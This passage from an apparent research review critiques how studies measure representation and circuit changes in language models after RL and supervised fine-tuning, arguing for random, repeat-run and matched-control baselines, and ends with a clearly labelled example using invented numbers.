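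The size of the updates also largely explains a second finding, that mid-training changes weights densely and RL changes them sparsely. Runwal and colleagues count a weight as changed if it moves by more than 1% of its value. Suppose the weights and their changes are independent and normally distributed, and the update is $r$ times as large as the weights. The expected share of changed weights is then

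$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(100\,r)$$

Nemotron-H combines attention with Mamba layers, a recurrent alternative to attention. For these two parts, the formula gives values close to the measured ones after mid-training and somewhat too low after RL:

| Part and stage | Relative size of update | Weights changed, measured | Weights changed, random update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, mid-training | 0.230 | 97.3% | 97.2% |
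| Mamba, mid-training | 0.138 | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| Attention, RL | 0.0007 | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Mamba, RL | 0.0003 | 6.1% | 1.9% |

So a random update of the same size would look dense in one stage and sparse in the other. The remaining gap after RL may exist because real weights include more values near zero than a normal distribution does.

A fair control would continue mid-training for 1,000 steps with the learning rate used for RL. If CKA again stayed above 0.999, RL's high CKA would reflect a small update rather than a special way of learning. Runwal and colleagues also ran RL on two data mixtures from the same mid-trained checkpoints, so measuring CKA between those models would show, without new training, how much of the small change depends on the data.

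Two mid-training runs, one with science data and one without, moved Granite's weights almost equally far, by 17.5% and 17.7% of their size, and the two updates had a cosine of 0.52. About half of the squared movement was therefore common to both. Without a repeat run on the same mixture, it is unclear how much of the other half comes from the science data. The mixture clearly affected performance, though. After RL on the same data, the model mid-trained with science data scored 52.9% on GPQA-Diamond, and the other scored 35.5%.

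CKA can stay near 1 even when RL changes a model in important ways. LLaMA's accuracy on 200 competition mathematics problems rose from 43.1% to 64.6% after RL, although no layer's CKA fell below 0.9996. The test with random updates showed that effective rank has the same limitation.

### Crosscoder latents after SFT and RL

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a closer comparison by training each of three models with SFT and with RL for one pass through the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They then trained crosscoders on the middle layer and compared the lengths of each latent's two directions. Most latents were shared after either method, but SFT produced many more that belonged almost entirely to one model. A crosscoder trained jointly on the base, SFT and RL models showed the same difference.

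On the same problems, the SFT models learned to imitate full solutions by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, while the RL models wrote their own solutions and were rewarded for correct final answers. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for SFT. By the same rule of thumb as before, the SFT update would be about 35 to 50 times larger, depending on how many steps RL took per batch. An SFT run at the lower learning rate, or one on the RL model's own correct solutions, would help separate these explanations.

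The crosscoder may exaggerate how much a concept's strength differs between the two models, because Shi and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which can shrink the weaker of a latent's two directions. If the penalty lowers every strength by 0.3, as in the earlier example, a concept with strengths of 1 in the tuned model and 0.9 in the base model gets directions of length 0.7 and 0.6. The tuned model's share of the total length is then 0.54, so the latent counts as shared. If the base strength is 0.4 instead, the lengths are 0.7 and 0.1, and the share rises to 0.88. That would pass a cutoff of 0.8, although the true share is only 0.71.

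Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder at each of five checkpoints and took the 50 latents most specific to the tuned model. For SFT, many of the same latents appeared at several checkpoints, but for RL, neighbouring checkpoints had almost none in common. Shi and colleagues concluded that RL keeps reorganizing the model's features. They report no crosscoders retrained with other seeds, which matters especially for this conclusion.

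They don't explain how they matched latents between crosscoders, although they note elsewhere that latents with the same number in independently trained crosscoders don't correspond. Even with good matching, the RL result could be noise. If RL makes no latent strongly specific, tiny differences decide which latents enter the top 50, and retraining the crosscoder on the *same* checkpoint might replace most of them. That retraining would be the appropriate baseline.

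The study's causal test also lacks a baseline. Shi and colleagues selected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, then identified latents that were more active in the RL model. Amplifying these latents in the base model made it answer some of the questions correctly. But the base model starts at 0% on such questions, so any disturbance that changes its answers can only help. On two benchmarks that they hadn't used to select the latents, the results were no better than guessing:

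| Benchmark | Options per question | Correct after amplification | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 4 | 23.3% and 24.0% | 25% |
| PIQA | 2 | 28.2% and 32.9% | 50% |

Some of the original benchmarks had better results, including 55.6% on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. The selected latents may therefore have a real effect, but the selection of questions guarantees some apparent improvement. Repeating the test with the same number of randomly chosen latents would show how much improvement comes from that selection alone. Fixed-SAE Track used random latents as a baseline when it removed latents linked to arithmetic.

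### Attention heads and circuits

A circuit is a set of model components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training it on science questions. Their method learns which attention heads must be swapped between two versions of a question to change the answer. Before training, the circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads. It kept about 68% of these heads after reinforcement learning and about 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

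These circuits are so large that two random ones would overlap substantially. If a trained model's circuit contains a fraction $q$ of all heads, chosen at random, it will on average include a fraction $q$ of the base circuit's heads.

| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the trained model's circuit | 265 | 296 |
| Base heads retained | 52% | 68% |
| Expected from random heads | 46% | 51% |
| Excess over chance | 6 points | 17 points |

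The random overlap has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so both circuits share more heads with the base than expected by chance. Correcting for chance also makes the relative difference between the methods look larger, because SFT's overlap is only a little above chance. But random selection is an easy baseline to beat, because some heads may be in nearly every circuit in this model, whatever the task.

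Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report how much the circuit changes when they repeat the search on the base model. If two searches of the base model with different seeds or questions shared only 70% of their heads, RL's 68% would be almost indistinguishable from no change. In a separate analysis of circuits during training, RL retained 69.8% after one pass through the data and 72.5% after two. They interpret the increase as possible recovery, but it could also be noise in the search.

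The starting point of the RL training is also unclear. The methods section describes RL as a continuation of the SFT model, while the results describe both SFT and RL as starting from the complete base circuit. If RL did start from the SFT model, its higher overlap would mean that it restored heads SFT had dropped, rather than preserved them.

The study also found that RL forgot less than SFT despite a larger KL divergence from the base model. This doesn't directly conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a smaller divergence predicts less forgetting, because they measured divergence on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the older tasks used to test forgetting.

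### A reference from within one model

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) provide the kind of reference that the circuit comparison lacks. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a numerical estimate towards it. For Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-tuned versions, they ranked the connections between components (edges) by how much they contributed to the effect. They then compared the top 5% of edges between models, and between low and high anchors in one model.

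| Sets of edges compared | Shared edges |
|---|---|
| Base and instruction-tuned model, same anchor direction | 64–66% |
| Low and high anchors, same model | 66–71% |
| Two random sets of equal size | about 5% |

The circuit overlap between the two models is 64–66%, but changing only the anchor within one model produces nearly as much turnover as changing the model. Most of the missing third is therefore weak evidence of an effect of instruction tuning. It is not safe to conclude either that tuning preserved most of the circuit, as a comparison with chance would suggest, or that it replaced a third of it, as a comparison with perfect overlap would suggest.

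The low and high anchors are different conditions, so the overlap between their circuits doesn't reflect measurement noise alone. A stricter baseline would split the questions in half and search for the same circuit in each half. If the two resulting circuits shared 90% of their edges, the changes from both the anchor and the tuning would be real. Owusu and colleagues' percentages can't serve as the noise level for the attention-head study, because its circuits contain about half of all heads rather than 5% of edges.

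Circuits with similar edge overlap can still function differently. Owusu and colleagues tested how much of the anchoring effect a small circuit recovers in the base version of Qwen with low anchors. The top 5% of edges selected in that condition recovered 92% of the effect, and those selected with high anchors recovered 99%. Edges selected in the instruction-tuned model recovered only 29%, and random edges recovered nothing. By this test, instruction tuning changed which edges matter. But single results like these are unreliable. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the edges selected for low anchors recovered 41% of the low-anchor effect, less than the 81% recovered by those selected for high anchors.

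### One score against four baselines

This example uses invented numbers. A researcher trains a model with RL for 1,000 steps on mathematics, then computes debiased CKA between the starting checkpoint and the trained model, using 1,000 texts and a layer chosen in advance. The score is 0.940.

The researcher then runs the same RL recipe twice more. A matched control starts from the same checkpoint and trains on ordinary text, with the same number of steps and learning-rate schedule. A no-signal control repeats the RL recipe and gives each prompt as many rewards as in a real run, but assigns them to answers at random. The researcher runs each control three times.

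| Hypothetical runs | Similarity to starting checkpoint | Average similarity to real RL runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real RL | 0.940, 0.943, 0.938 | 0.980 |
| Ordinary text | 0.969, 0.972, 0.970 | 0.925 |
| RL with random rewards | 0.944, 0.941, 0.945 | 0.975 |

Each baseline permits a different conclusion:

| Baseline | Strongest sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| None | The similarity between this model and its starting checkpoint is 0.940. |
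| Chance level: the highest of 200 shuffled scores is 0.005 | The layer's representation of these texts is still related to the one before RL. |
| Repeat runs | In these three runs, RL changed the layer by more than the runs differ from each other, and much of the change was the same each time. |
| Matched control | This RL recipe changed the layer more than the same number of steps on ordinary text did, and mostly in a different way. |
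| No-signal control | Much of the RL change also occurs when the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. |

The statements about the kind of change use the earlier agreement formula, which also works for debiased CKA. Agreement is 0.83 between two real RL runs, so they changed the layer in similar ways, but only 0.15 between real RL and ordinary text. The comparison with the matched control also passes a test of size, since all three RL scores are below all three control scores. This gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, if the researcher predicted the direction in advance.

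Comparing with runs trained on random rewards changes the interpretation of the same 0.940. These runs have an agreement of 0.78 with real RL runs, close to the 0.83 between two real runs. Random-reward and real runs also have overlapping scores with the starting checkpoint, and a test for a larger change under real rewards gives p = 0.10. The difference from ordinary text therefore seems to come mainly from the prompts, the model's own answers or the RL procedure, rather than from information about which answers were correct.

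To conclude that this information had no effect on the layer, the researcher would still need an equivalence test and probably more runs. The small difference between agreements of 0.83 and 0.78 could be noise, or it could contain the change that makes the model better at mathematics. To find out, the researcher could compare the accuracy of the real and random-reward models, then test whether restoring the layer's original weights removes the advantage of real rewards.
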